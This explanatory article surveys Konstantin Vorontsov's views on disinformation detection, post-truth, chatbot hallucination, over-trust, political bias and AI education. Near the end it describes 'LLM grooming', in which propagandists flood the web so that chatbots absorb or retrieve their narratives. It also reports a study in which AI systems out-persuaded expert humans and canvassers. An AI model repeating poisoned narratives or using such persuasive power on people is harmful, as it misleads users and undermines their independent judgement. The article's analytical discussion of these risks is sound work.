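# Konstantin Vorontsov's public lectures and interviews on the risks of generative AI

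## His warnings about false information before ChatGPT

Konstantin Vorontsov is a Russian researcher in machine learning, the field of computer science in which programs learn rules from examples. He is a professor at Moscow State University (MSU) and holds the honorary title of Professor of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He has spoken publicly about false information online since 2021, and since ChatGPT's release he has also discussed generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, sound or video. His early warnings were mostly about lies that people write and computers help spread.

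### Career and written record

Vorontsov graduated from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) in 1994 and earned a Doctor of Science, the higher Russian research degree, in 2010. Intelligent Systems' *Konstantin Vorontsov*, a profile on an MIPT department's site, credits him with more than 115 papers. He also wrote an introductory machine-learning course for Coursera and helped create the reference site MachineLearning.ru, according to Yandex School of Data Analysis' *Konstantin Vorontsov*. By August 2024 he headed a laboratory of machine learning and semantic analysis at Moscow State University, as well as one department there and two at MIPT. He listed these posts in *О преподавании искусственного интеллекта и машинного обучения* (2024), a talk to teachers in the Tyumen region on teaching AI.

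Much of his research concerns topic models. A topic model takes a large collection of documents and sorts the vocabulary into topics, without anyone naming the topics beforehand. The result is two tables of numbers: Φ holds the probability of each word within each topic, and Θ holds the share of each topic in each document. Many different pairs of tables fit the same collection about equally well, so the researcher has to say what a good answer looks like. Vorontsov's method, additive regularization, does this by adding extra criteria to the quantity that the computer maximises:

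L(Φ, Θ) + τ₁R₁(Φ, Θ) + … + τₙRₙ(Φ, Θ) → max

L measures how well the tables fit the texts. Each R rewards a desirable property, and its weight τ sets how much that property counts. *Iterative Improvement of an Additively Regularized Topic Model* (2024) describes one such criterion, which pushes the topics apart so that they do not duplicate one another. *AutoTM 2.0* (2024) cites Vorontsov for the method and for BigARTM, an open-source library that applies it to large collections.

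A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Mikhail Tikhomirov, a researcher at MSU, gives an example in *Большие языковые модели* (2025): which is more plausible, "I ate a fried nail" or "I ate a fried steak"? A language model gives the steak a higher probability. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Gubanov (2026), in another lecture titled *Большие языковые модели*, explains that this is basically all the model does, although its scale gives it a general command of language and the ability to solve many kinds of task. Predicting the next token doesn't involve checking whether the sentence is true, so the output can be fluent but false.

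Few documents record what Vorontsov thinks about the risks. The earliest is a set of slides for his talk *Технологии искусственного интеллекта и безопасность информационного пространства* (2021), on AI and the security of the information space. A long interview with the popular-science portal Scientific Russia came next, followed by Sputnik's article *Why Russia's Approach to Artificial Intelligence May Save Civilization* (2024), in which a reporter for the Russian state news agency mixes Vorontsov's remarks with the agency's own framing. Slides also survive from two talks on related subjects, *Фундаментальные проблемы технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2023), on fundamental problems of AI, and *Мастерская знаний* (2024), on a "knowledge workshop" for organising what people already know.

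The Scientific Russia interview is undated, but it probably took place in the year between the 2021 talk and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Vorontsov refers to the talk as a past event, describes his MSU laboratory as still being set up, and never mentions ChatGPT.

### The talk of 23 November 2021

At a meeting on AI and information security held by the Presidium, the Academy's governing body, Vorontsov spoke about using AI to protect the state and society from harmful information. Most of the programme dealt instead with the safety of AI systems themselves. One of the two main reports, later published as Avetisyan's *Кибербезопасность в контексте искусственного интеллекта* (2022), was about building AI systems that people can trust throughout the systems' working life. In its resolution, *Искусственный интеллект в контексте информационной безопасности* (2021), the Presidium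 called for a method of assessing trust in AI, a council on the security of information technology and new laboratories, but none of the action points mentioned fakes or post-truth.

Post-truth is a state of public debate in which emotion and personal belief count for more than facts. Vorontsov told the meeting that post-truth had become possible because information technology had got out of control. He called post-truth an instrument of "soft power" in hybrid wars, which combine military force with economic and informational pressure. He said it is presented as "other facets of the truth", replaces news with entertainment and eventually destroys a society's "sociocultural code". He did not define that code on the slides.

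Computer scientists were already working on part of the problem, which they called fake-news detection. Vorontsov used a 2020 review by Estela Saquete and colleagues to outline the field, went through its seven tasks, and then showed a slide headed "Something is missing". He argued that fakes are neither the only nor the strongest tool of post-truth politics. Propagandists also use half-truths, omission and psychological pressure, and a program that looks only for false statements will miss these.

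His own list has twelve tasks. Several ask whether a text can be trusted:

- detecting deception, rumours and hoaxes
- checking facts automatically
- catching clickbait, the headlines that misrepresent the article beneath them
- rating the credibility of sources

One task covers manipulative techniques and another covers omission, since a writer can mislead with true sentences. Another is to identify who holds which position on a disputed question and how polarized opinion has become. The most ambitious is to identify "ideologemes" and "mythologemes", the stock units that make up the worldview of an ideology or a myth. Three more are to predict readers' emotional reactions, identify the target audience and predict how fast the message will spread. The list ends with open aggression, such as threats, incitement and recruitment to extremism.

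Behind the twelve tasks Vorontsov saw four types of machine-learning problem.

- **Labelling a whole text.** The program reads one message and assigns a category, for instance deceptive or honest.
- **Labelling a pair of texts.** Given a claim and an article, the program decides whether the article agrees, disagrees, discusses the claim without taking sides or has nothing to do with it. This is stance detection. Omission belongs here too, because a missing fact shows up only beside a fuller account.
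- **Marking fragments.** The program highlights the phrases that carry a manipulative device. Vorontsov's list of verbal signs includes needless repetition, a categorical tone, impersonal verbs and a lack of detail about time and place.
- **Grouping texts without labels.** The program sorts a collection into clusters of similar opinion when nobody has listed the opinions in advance. Topic models do this work.

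The slides also gave the accuracy that researchers had reached by then.

| Task | Results on the 2021 slides |
|---|---|
| Deception | 70–92% (accuracy or F-measure, depending on the task) |
| Stance | F1 up to 97% on news; accuracy up to 68% on Twitter |
| Controversy and polarisation | accuracy 73–83% on Wikipedia |
| Clickbait | F1 up to 68%; accuracy up to 86% |
| Credibility of a source or story | accuracy up to 81% |

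Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. F1, the usual form of the F-measure, combines the share of a program's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. If 20 of 100 headlines are clickbait, a program that labels every headline honest has an accuracy of 80% but an F1 of zero. So the drop from 97% on news to 68% on Twitter does not show how much harder Twitter is, because the two figures are different measures.

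Vorontsov concluded that modern methods could "quite" solve these tasks, but his own slides contain reasons for doubt. He noted that deception detectors transfer poorly from one dataset to another, and that credibility research has many datasets that can't be compared and no agreed standard. Detectors also raise many false alarms when deceptive articles are rare. If 10 of 1,000 articles are deceptive and a detector is right 92% of the time on both kinds, it will catch about 9 of the 10 but also flag about 79 honest articles. A fact-checker could use such a detector as a first filter, but a regulator who used it to block pages would mostly block honest ones.

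### Two texts on one event

In the most concrete part of the talk, which was also the closest to his own research, Vorontsov compared two news texts about the same event. The names "Poroshenko" (Petro Poroshenko, president of Ukraine from 2014 to 2019), "Russia" and "Ukraine" occur equally often in both. The texts express opposing opinions, but a program that only counts names cannot tell them apart.

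Two invented sentences illustrate the difference: "Poroshenko accused Russia of betraying Ukraine" and "In Russia, critics accused Poroshenko of betraying Ukraine". Each name appears once in both sentences, but Poroshenko and Russia have different roles. In the first, Poroshenko is the grammatical subject and Russia is the agent, the one who does the betraying. In the second, Poroshenko is the object and Russia is only the place where the critics speak. Vorontsov found the same pattern in his two real texts. The texts also differed in emotional tone, with negative words attached to "Russia" and "the Kremlin" in one and to "Kyiv" and "Ukraine" in the other.

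From this he drew a working definition of an opinion as a stable combination of words, the roles that people and countries play in the sentence, and the tone attached to them. In a 2020 paper with D. G. Feldman and T. R. Sadekova, he had built a topic model on that idea. The model treats words, roles and tones as separate vocabularies and looks for combinations that recur across many texts. Each recurring combination counts as one opinion, and the researcher does not have to know beforehand which camps exist.

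Both clues can mislead, though. *Sentiment Frames for Attitude Extraction in Russian* (2020) gives the headline "White House Blocked 2018 Statement Condemning Russia". Two names appear next to the negative words "blocked" and "condemning", but the headline doesn't show the writer's attitude to either. *SRL4ORL* (2017) points out a similar weakness in using roles. The person with the feeling is on the receiving end of the verb in "the vote pleased her" but takes the role of the doer in "she feared the vote". A program therefore has to take the verb into account to identify whose opinion it has found.

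Researchers have since begun to give this kind of work to language models. *RuOpinionNE-2024* (2025) describes a task on Russian news that comes close to Vorontsov's example: for every opinion in a text, the program must identify who holds it, whom it concerns, whether it is positive or negative, and the exact words that show this. The baseline method gives a language model a written instruction, with no hand-made list of verbal signs. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) covers the subject of his example, the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. It uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to tag 810 articles on major events of the war with their main concepts and actors, and groups the tags by the outlets' countries. For the attack on the Mariupol hospital, the tags for one group of outlets included "denazification" and "Russian defense ministry", while those for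 another included "war crimes" and "civilian casualties".

Russian media in the corpus scored as deeply negative, which the authors found counterintuitive for outlets aligned with the state. A report of shelling is full of grim words whichever side its writer supports, so the tone of a whole article is a poor guide to its stance. This supports Vorontsov's choice to attach tone to each name separately. Neither work measures deception or stance as his slides did, so neither updates his 2021 percentages with comparable figures. GPT-3.5 was several generations old by 2026, and newer models may well do better.

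### Bubbles, decoys and three levels of defence

In the Scientific Russia interview, Vorontsov cautioned that his claim that technology had run out of control "can be misinterpreted if it is taken out of context". People have always lied, he said, and they prefer lies that comfort them, but now anyone could reach millions, and search engines, recommendation systems and advertising networks fed people's preferences back to them. This creates an information bubble, in which people mostly see claims they already believe. As an example, he cited a survey by the state pollster VCIOM and said that about half of Russians, including government officials, believe that the moon landings were faked. He thought the belief was popular because it makes a geopolitical rival look weak and deceitful.

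Later research supports part of this. An interviewer for The New Times summarised work by the economist Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues, who found that X's algorithms promote a right-wing agenda and affect political choice. This is evidence that platforms shape opinion, but the mechanism differs somewhat from the bubble Vorontsov described, because an algorithm that favours one side can change people's existing beliefs as well as confirm them.

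He also worried about machine-made fakes, but insisted that the danger lay in how people use the technology. He said a neural network could produce millions of false news items a minute, and compared them to the decoys a missile releases to confuse air defences. If 200 false versions of an event are circulating, readers may lose track of the true one even if no single fake convinces them.

Vorontsov proposed defences at three levels. At the state level, he wanted large-scale monitoring of information. Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, already blocked sites that spread terrorism, extremism or drugs, but the law largely did not cover fakes and "ideological" warfare. He thought fact-checking organisations, most of them run by journalists and volunteers, needed better search tools. For individual readers, he imagined browser software that would warn of manipulation, pseudoscience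 or omission and link to evidence and other opinions. It would not block anything, because he considered forbidding people to read such texts "impossible and even inappropriate".

He expected such tools to arrive as surely as anti-spam filters had followed spam. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone wants spam, while Vorontsov himself says that people want the lies that suit them. A reader who enjoys a conspiracy theory therefore has good reason to switch the warning off.

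Vorontsov called the usual advice to think critically "empty words" because nearly everyone believes they already do. Nine people in ten, he said, think they are smarter than average. He wanted schools to teach information hygiene, the habit of asking where a piece of information comes from, whether its source gains by distorting it and what ideology may lie behind it. The courses would cover cognitive biases, propaganda techniques and the history of scientific error, and pupils would learn from real cases. He offered no evidence that such courses work. His 2024 talk to the Tyumen teachers was about how to train AI specialists, and information hygiene did not appear on his slides.

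### Who decides what counts as an attack

Unlike a false date or an invented quotation, an "ideological attack" or damage to a "sociocultural code" cannot be checked against a record. Whoever defines these terms decides which opinions count as threats, and Vorontsov's plan would make the state partly responsible for monitoring them. His 2021 slides add to this concern because he described information war as an assault on a society's "established public ideology". Read literally, that description covers a good deal of ordinary political opposition.

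The labels depend on who applies them. Agapova, Dyachenko and Dyuzhikov (2024), in *Post-truth как столкновение цивилизаций Запада и России*, treat post-truth as a clash between the West and Russia and set out to analyse attempts to destroy the cultural core of Russian civilisation. In Lebid's interview *Diana Dutsyk* (2026), published in Ukraine, Dutsyk names Russia as the source of a disinformation campaign that she says will outlast the war. Better software would not settle that dispute, because someone has to label the examples it learns from.

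Institutions might protect the public from false information, up to a point. Adamkiewicz (2022), in *The Destructive Nature of Mendasious Information in Security Policy*, argues that despotic rulers manipulate the information used in security policy, while democracies subject such manipulation to control. On that view, Vorontsov's three levels protect the public only if they are independent enough to correct one another. Nazarenko's MSU lecture *Искусственный интеллект в эпоху постправды* describes a Russian fact-checking project, run by the organisation Dialog Regions, that takes signals from executive authorities and checks some claims with their help, which leaves it badly placed to check the authorities themselves.

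"We cannot ban everything," Vorontsov said in the interview, calling for a balance between security and freedom of speech. He said this balance would have to rest on public consensus, "an explicit or implicit agreement between authorities and civil society". His preference for warning readers over imposing bans is consistent with this view and limits the harm a wrong label can do.

Much of the difficulty is that the agreement would be "implicit", so officials could infer it from silence and citizens would have no terms to read or contest. Vorontsov did not say who would speak for civil society, who would audit the monitoring or how the writer of a wrongly flagged text could appeal. It is also unclear whether texts would be judged on their truth. In the same interview he praised China for its "positive" propaganda about Mao Zedong, whose decisions the official account rates as 70% right and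 30% wrong. "Of course, it's all made up," he added, but he said that believing it makes it easier for a country to look ahead. A detector of "destructive" ideas built on Vorontsov's values would let that ratio through, even though a detector of falsehood would flag it.

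## What he says language models can and cannot do, and what follows for work and education

In 2021 Vorontsov was worried about lies that people write and computers spread. ChatGPT writes the text itself, so his later remarks, most of them from the April 2024 Sputnik article, are about what such a program can do and how far people should rely on it. He called ChatGPT a revolutionary breakthrough and said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was close to being intelligent. He also said that a chatbot cannot think, that it mixes up facts, and that people trust it more than they should.

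### The date of the remarks

Sputnik published the article on 22 April 2024 and doesn't name the occasion for Vorontsov's remarks, but they are probably about a year older. He says that "in late March" researchers saw "glimpses of general artificial intelligence" in GPT-4. That fits March 2023. Hot Air's *Latest ChatGPT showing "sparks" of human intelligence* (2023) reported on 26 March that Microsoft scientists had just released a paper claiming to see such "sparks" in the model. The change from "sparks" to "glimpses" would be expected if the word was translated into Russian and back. The article also mentions a study from August 2023 and a speech that Vladimir Putin gave that November, but both are in the reporter's own passages, so they don't help date Vorontsov's remarks.

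When Vorontsov says that models "so far" lack some skill, he may have been right in the spring of 2023 but out of date by the time Sputnik printed it. The English is also unreliable in at least one place. Sputnik quotes him as saying that a chatbot "does make decisions except for what word to generate next", right after he denies that it makes decisions. A "not" has evidently dropped out, and he must have meant that the chatbot decides only the next word.

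His other known appearances from 2023 and 2024 were before academics and teachers.

| Date | Occasion | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | Meeting of the Academy's mathematicians, Steklov Mathematical Institute, Moscow | Fundamental problems of AI technologies |
| 21 August 2024 | Teachers' forum of the Tyumen region | Teaching AI from school to university |
| 15 October 2024 | Plenary session of a conference on generative AI, Moscow State University | Problems in applying AI |
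| 16 October 2024 | Science and education section of the same conference | The "knowledge workshop" |

The first talk is in the Steklov Institute's video library, under a session on Russia's scientific and technical sovereignty. The October 2024 conference programme allots each plenary speaker seven to ten minutes. The full title of his second talk, as listed there, describes a move from information search to turning "collective reason" into a tool.

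### Close to intelligence, but unable to think

Vorontsov told Sputnik that "so far, nothing holistic has been created that we could call artificial intelligence". He described what existed as a set of separate tools for prediction and for automating decisions. But he also said that GPT-4, after training on terabytes of text, had acquired many unexpected abilities that "it had never been taught".

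The two statements do not fit together easily. Engineers build and train a spam filter and a speech recogniser separately, each for its own job. But a single language model can compose songs, write screenplays and imitate a user's style, to use OpenAI's examples from the article. Vorontsov did not define "holistic". He may have meant something more than breadth, perhaps lasting goals or some contact with the physical world.

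The phrase "never been taught" also needs qualifying. Gubanov (2026), in the lecture on language models used in the previous section, dates one such ability to GPT-3 in 2020. When a user includes a few solved examples in the question, the model continues the pattern without further training. Nobody trained it on that particular task, but its training texts were full of lists, translations and worked exercises, so the ability has a source in those texts even if no engineer planned it.

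Vorontsov slightly misattributed the "glimpses" to "researchers behind the latest version of GPT-4". They were reported in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper from Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in OpenAI's model because it was using it in its Bing search engine. Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of a general intelligence. They also described its weaknesses, including trouble with tasks that require planning ahead, and connected these with the way it writes one word after another. Their assessment is similar to Vorontsov's own verdict of close but not there yet.

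Vorontsov denies that chatbots think, on the grounds that they only ever choose the next word. This is true of their output, but it doesn't tell us how much computation goes into each choice. To continue "4,817 plus 2,356 equals", a program has to find 7,173. It may have memorised the answer or done the addition, and it could print the result one token at a time in either case. If choosing words one by one ruled out thinking, it would also rule out GPT-4 having been "close" to intelligence.

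Later methods weakened the argument further. Gubanov lists chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, among the techniques of the period from 2022. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. It can therefore use a result from the third line in the tenth, and carry out a long calculation through the word-by-word prediction that had seemed to limit it.

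In July 2025 two models of this kind, one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language and scored high enough for a gold medal. If "it cannot 'think'" is a claim about what a program can accomplish, these results contradict it. Vorontsov could still mean that there is no one having the thoughts. That would fit his complaint that people see a "character" and a "personality" in the chatbot, and mathematical proofs could not show whether he is right about that.

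He also said that the model and its parameters were no match for the volume of the human brain. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training. They have no agreed equivalent in a brain, so the comparison doesn't establish how large a model would have to be to count as intelligent.

His slides for the Tyumen teachers include a better test. They open with puzzles that the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in 1967. Each shows two groups of six pictures, and the player has to find the rule that separates them. Vorontsov wrote that people solve these almost instantly, but that they are hard for computers. He then asked what makes us confident that we have the right rule. Two reasons are that it sorts all twelve pictures correctly and that it is simple. With so few examples, many rules will fit, and a learner may settle on a wrong one, which he called a "prejudice".

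Bongard's puzzles suggest looking for the difference between people and machines in tasks that people find easy. François Chollet, then at Google, used much the same idea for ARC, a test he introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. In December 2024, four months after the Tyumen talk, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with much more computing power. The result shows that a program can find rules from a handful of examples, which Vorontsov had described as hard for computers. It doesn't show how o3 would do on Bongard's puzzles, which use pictures instead of coloured grids.

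### Why models produce falsehoods

Vorontsov described two ways AI gets facts wrong. He said it "can distort and mix facts in bizarre ways" while generating text. According to Sputnik's paraphrase, it also learns falsehoods from articles that spread distorted information.

A hallucination is a false statement in fluent and confident language, and a model can produce one even when its sources are accurate. For example, a model might be trained on accurate biographies of two chemists who worked in the same city in the same decade. When a user asks where the first one studied, the model names the second one's university, because that name also makes a plausible end to the sentence. Removing every dishonest article from the training texts would not have prevented this mistake. By contrast, a model that repeats a widely printed rumour has faithfully reproduced sources that were wrong.

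He added that language models could not yet quote a text word for word, link to primary sources or judge how far a source can be trusted. The first two gaps have narrowed a great deal, and for models with search tools the statement was already out of date on both when Sputnik published it. Gubanov dates the connection of models to search tools and external memory to the stage that began in 2022. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the web or a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. The model can then quote a sentence exactly and link to the page.

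Judging whether a source is reliable is harder than finding one. If the search returns a false article, the model may quote it word for word and supply a working link. The linked page also may not support the sentence that cites it. In his 2021 slides, Vorontsov described credibility research as a field without an agreed standard. He told Sputnik it seemed "inevitable" that researchers would merge such work with language models. The merger has gone furthest in finding sources, where a program can check whether it has succeeded.

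Search tools have not ended hallucination. In March 2026 Gubanov still listed it as part of the nature of language models, and counted the lack of up-to-date information as a separate problem. The distinction makes sense, because a model can use search to find the result of yesterday's election and still mix up two candidates when it writes the answer.

He told Sputnik that when developers at Google first discovered the problem, they feared "an ocean of lies" in which a drop of truth would be lost. The article gives no name or document to support the story. He had raised a similar worry in the interview before ChatGPT, about millions of fake news items acting as decoys. Those fakes depended on someone wanting them, whereas a hallucinating chatbot can spread falsehoods even when its developer and its user are both trying to get the facts right.

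### Trust in a fluent machine

Vorontsov said people get the impression that a chatbot can think and "that it is smart and knows a lot", which he called untrue. He saw the danger in the model's ability to write fully meaningful text. A person who writes clearly about contract law has usually studied it, so readers have learned to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. But a language model is about as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, so its fluency is not a reliable sign.

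Sputnik's reporter adds that some people, having "humanized" the software, hand their responsibility over to it and take its output at face value. This is a paraphrase, so the wording may not be Vorontsov's, but it follows from what he says about character and personality. People delegate to a colleague partly because the colleague can be ashamed or lose a job over a mistake. A chatbot that apologises politely gives the same impression of accountability, although it faces neither consequence.

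He offered no figures to show that most users behave like this. HSE University reported in November 2026 that 41% of people in Russia say AI has a positive impact and 11% see it negatively. That shows goodwill toward the technology but doesn't measure how often people check its answers, since someone who welcomes AI may still check every one. A proper test would give people chatbot answers with planted errors and count how many errors they catch.

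Better models may make the problem worse. If a chatbot were wrong half the time, its users would soon learn to check. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a user could ask twenty questions with better than even odds of seeing no error, and checking would then look like a waste of time. Yet someone who relied on ten such answers would have about a one in four chance of using at least one false answer.

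In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of that year's Olympiad problems and wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to trust its reasoning or decide whether it thinks. Few answers can be checked this way. For a summary of a war or a piece of medical advice, a person has to compare the answer with the evidence. Vorontsov's advice to double-check therefore matters most in the subjects he has cared about since 2021, where checking is slow and the evidence is disputed.

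### Work and teaching

Vorontsov's recorded claims about employment concern a shortage of workers. Neither the Sputnik article nor the Tyumen slides contains a forecast of job losses from AI or an opinion on whether pupils should use chatbots.

According to the Tyumen slides, the Russian economy will need about 20,000 AI specialists a year by 2030. The total in the conclusion is "hundreds of thousands", with about 20 engineers for each mathematician, plus millions of skilled users. The slides do not show where these figures come from. Training 200,000 people at 20,000 graduates a year would take ten years, so the annual target and the total are consistent only over a long period, or if Russia already has a large part of the workforce it needs.

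Vorontsov thought the harder problem was finding teachers. He proposed that each student solve about 20 real problems from different parts of the economy before graduating, preferably each for an actual Russian client. But he wrote that hardly any teachers have solved or taught that many.

This kind of teaching takes a lot of people's time. In "My first scientific paper", an MIPT course designed by Vadim Strijov, each student gets a separate research problem, the person who set it and owns the data, and a consultant already working on something related. The consultant, often an older student, gives about four hours a week. More than 600 students have taken the course since 2011, and about half of their papers are published. If 20,000 students took it at once, consulting alone would take 80,000 hours a week, equal to 2,000 full-time jobs.

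His remedy was a national repository of problems, which he nicknamed a "mutual aid fund". Each entry would contain an introduction for beginners, lectures, open data, working code for a basic solution and a live competition. He said the competition site Kaggle has data and contests but no teaching material, while most university courses have teaching material that outsiders cannot use. A shared repository would save teachers from inventing 20 problems each, but it would not provide the four hours a week.

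For schools, he began with a small exercise in which pupils take the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in several languages and work out how a computer could tell the languages apart. One method is to count the most frequent sequences of three letters. The exercise needs only school mathematics, and it teaches pupils to keep some texts back for testing, because testing a program on the texts used to build it doesn't show whether it works on new ones. Although he presented the exercise as a first step in machine learning, that lesson would also help anyone judging a company's claims about its chatbot.

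Vorontsov described one use of AI in marking, a Russian competition that ran from December 2019 to June 2022, in which teams built programs to find errors of meaning in school exam essays. It offered 100 million roubles in prizes for Russian-language essays and the same amount for English. The organisers distinguished 152 types of error, and the programs had to explain each error they marked. In one example on his slides, a pupil attributes a saying about man and nature to the writer Dmitry Merezhkovsky, and the correction names another author. Chatbots also make this kind of mistake, so a program that catches it in a pupil's essay could in principle catch it in a model's answer. Vorontsov later wanted chatbots themselves to do something similar.

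The shortage Vorontsov describes could be smaller if AI also does some of the work. Pyotr Ototsky, who studies AI in government at the Russian presidential academy RANEPA, spoke on generative AI and the labour market at the same October 2024 conference as Vorontsov. In slides from November 2024, Ototsky argued that generative AI speeds up work considerably and that its mass use could make up for Russia's lack of staff. The slides chart an "effective" number of workers alongside the actual number. On such a measure, 100 people who each do 10% more work with the help of a tool would count as 110.

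That reasoning applies more readily to the engineers Vorontsov discusses than to the teachers. Much of an engineer's job is writing and adapting code, which a model can speed up, so a forecast of 20,000 new specialists a year may be too high if each of them gets more done. Faster coding is less help to a student who needs an experienced person to point out that the problem is badly posed. A chatbot might take over some of that supervision too, but to judge its advice, the student would need some of the training that Vorontsov says is in short supply.

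## Whether he sees generative AI as a threat

Vorontsov thinks generative AI can do serious harm, but he attributes that harm to people. In the interview before ChatGPT's release, he mainly blamed those who misuse technology, while in the Sputnik article he asked more of those who build it. In his known remarks, he does not predict that AI systems will themselves turn against people.

### From the axe to the civilisational approach

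Vorontsov thinks that people create threats to each other and that technology should not be blamed. When Scientific Russia's interviewer suggested that information technology was just a tool, he answered, "So is an axe." He said a person can use an axe to build a house or to murder an old woman, as in "the famous novel", evidently *Crime and Punishment*. He also said that the technology behind fake news and fake videos was "unlucky" to have appeared in the post-truth era.

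The comparison with an axe is weaker than the rest of the interview. Vorontsov had already said that search engines and recommendation systems contribute largely to information bubbles. The design of a recommendation system affects what millions of people read, even if they all mean well, whereas an axe doesn't influence what its owner wants to do with it. Vorontsov also holds software makers responsible, although nobody blames the blacksmith for a murder committed with an axe. He said they had to choose "the light or the dark side", and that he would never work on a technology that generates fakes but would gladly build one that recognises them.

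The line between detecting manipulation and producing it was easier to draw at the time. A language model that can recognise a manipulative article can usually write one too, and developers often need machine-made fakes to train a detector. A developer can still refuse to build a tool for propagandists, but it is harder to limit a general-purpose model to detection.

Vorontsov also mentioned forecasts that AI would surpass human intelligence within two or three decades. He asked why Ray Kurzweil and other futurists so often imagine an apocalypse, though Kurzweil is an odd example, since he is best known for optimism about machine intelligence. Vorontsov argued that such forecasters project today's technocratic and individualistic thinking into the future. He summed up that thinking as "I did it because I can", and wanted to replace it with "I did it for the sake of preserving and developing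 human civilization".

This principle appears in the Sputnik article as the "civilizational approach", which holds that anyone who creates a technology, business or law affecting many people should ask, "What am I doing this for?" Vorontsov said that humanity had already created many technologies that could end its existence, and was now responsible for preserving what billions of years of evolution had produced. A milder form of the question appears in his August 2024 slides for the Tyumen teachers, where one purpose of the proposed problem repository is to show society why it needs digitalisation. The slides do not discuss AI as a threat.

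The question is flawed because almost every developer has a good answer to it. The builders of a recommendation system can honestly reply that they help people find things they enjoy. Vorontsov admitted in the interview that making money and improving the world are not always compatible goals, but he did not suggest who should check the developers' answers.

### Sputnik's claim about Russia

Sputnik, which the Russian state owns through the media group Rossiya Segodnya, ran the article under a headline suggesting that "Russia's Approach" might save civilisation. The text adds that Russia can offer a new way of developing AI, based on its technological expertise and "traditional values". The reporter wrote that sentence and the passage in which Putin calls a Western monopoly on AI dangerous. Vorontsov's quoted remarks do not mention Russia, and what he asks of developers would apply equally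 in Russia and the United States.

He cares about national interests. His 2021 talk was about protecting the Russian state and society, and the Tyumen slides list technological sovereignty among the benefits of his repository. But he doesn't claim in either that Russian developers are more responsible than others.

Other accounts of Russia's use of AI are much less flattering. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), published by Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, examines how Russia and China have built AI into their information manipulation abroad. A state that uses AI this way would fail Vorontsov's test, whatever values it claims to hold.

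### Lies, bias and repeated errors

Vorontsov said Google's developers feared an "ocean of lies." He had used a very similar image in an earlier interview, so the wording may be his own, even if the developers did have that fear.

Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, reports that the French agency Viginum exposed a network of 193 pro-Kremlin websites in February 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project put the network's output at roughly three million articles. Re: Russia, another analysis site, distinguishes two ways of using language models for manipulation. In "scaling lies", propagandists use a model to write their material in bulk. In "LLM grooming", they try to corrupt the models themselves, for example by filling the web with text that chatbots will later learn from or find in a search. For this purpose, the articles can be badly written and have hardly any human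 readers. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, says the important thing is that algorithms can find them.

Vorontsov's decoys were meant to confuse people, but grooming can influence someone who never sees the decoys and only asks a chatbot a question.

It also fits his explanation of political bias, that a model takes on the outlook of whatever it has "learnt" from most. He cited a study, which Sputnik doesn't name, that described ChatGPT's politics as those of an average software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area: liberal, green and environmentalist. The reporter added another study, *More human than human* (2023), by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues. They asked the chatbot to answer a political questionnaire first as itself and then as a supporter of particular parties, and repeated this many times because the answers vary. Its ordinary answers were closest to those it gave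 as a supporter of the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had used an older model than the ones behind ChatGPT. When they asked GPT-4 the questions, it mostly declined to give an opinion. A questionnaire can therefore miss the bias that matters more in practice, such as bias in which facts a chatbot includes when asked to summarise a dispute.

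The builders of TildeOpen, an open model for European languages, removed some training text because of the risk it posed. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes two filters. One drops websites blacklisted as disinformation sources, in any language. The other removes Russian-language text on certain topics, because most Russian web pages come from inside Russia, where the law suppresses alternatives to the state's view. A model trained on that text would learn what people were allowed to publish, which may differ a good deal from what they thought. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a study of open models and Russian disinformation, calls language an "ideological switch", so the bias may also vary with the language of the question.

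Training text is only part of the explanation, though. Bay Area engineers write a small share of the web, so if ChatGPT did share their politics, later training may be part of the cause, since a company and its raters decide then which answers are good. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is a clearer case because people chose its bias deliberately. Detector Media reports that built-in barriers stop it from answering questions about the Tiananmen Square events or the Hong Kong protests. This case supports Vorontsov's claim about where the danger comes from.

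His remaining worry was that if millions of people use a chatbot, its errors can become widespread misconceptions. If 100 million people use one and 1% of them ask a question that it always gets wrong, a million people receive the same false answer, each in a private conversation where no other reader can object. Vorontsov called widespread misconceptions an "anti-civilization phenomenon". Komashko (2024), in *ChatGPT, Text, Information*, a Russian paper on chatbots and the media, calls it a myth that chatbot misinformation could do irreparable damage to civilisation. Vorontsov did not say that the damage would be irreparable, so the two views are closer than they sound. Developers can correct a chatbot's mistake once they know about it, but the correction may never reach the people who already believe the answer.

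### How far chatbots change people's minds

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems they tested were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Vorontsov was right to take fluent AI seriously as a means of influence.

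His worry about bias is different, because a biased chatbot influences people who have not asked for an argument. A bias picked up by accident from training text only slants the answers, whereas a system built to persuade can tailor its arguments to the person it is talking to.

An accidental bias would therefore probably have less effect on any one issue. Its effects could still add up over many subjects and years, and if it moved even one voter in a hundred to the other side, it could decide a close election. But the greater danger is probably a campaign to persuade people, which someone would have to decide to run.

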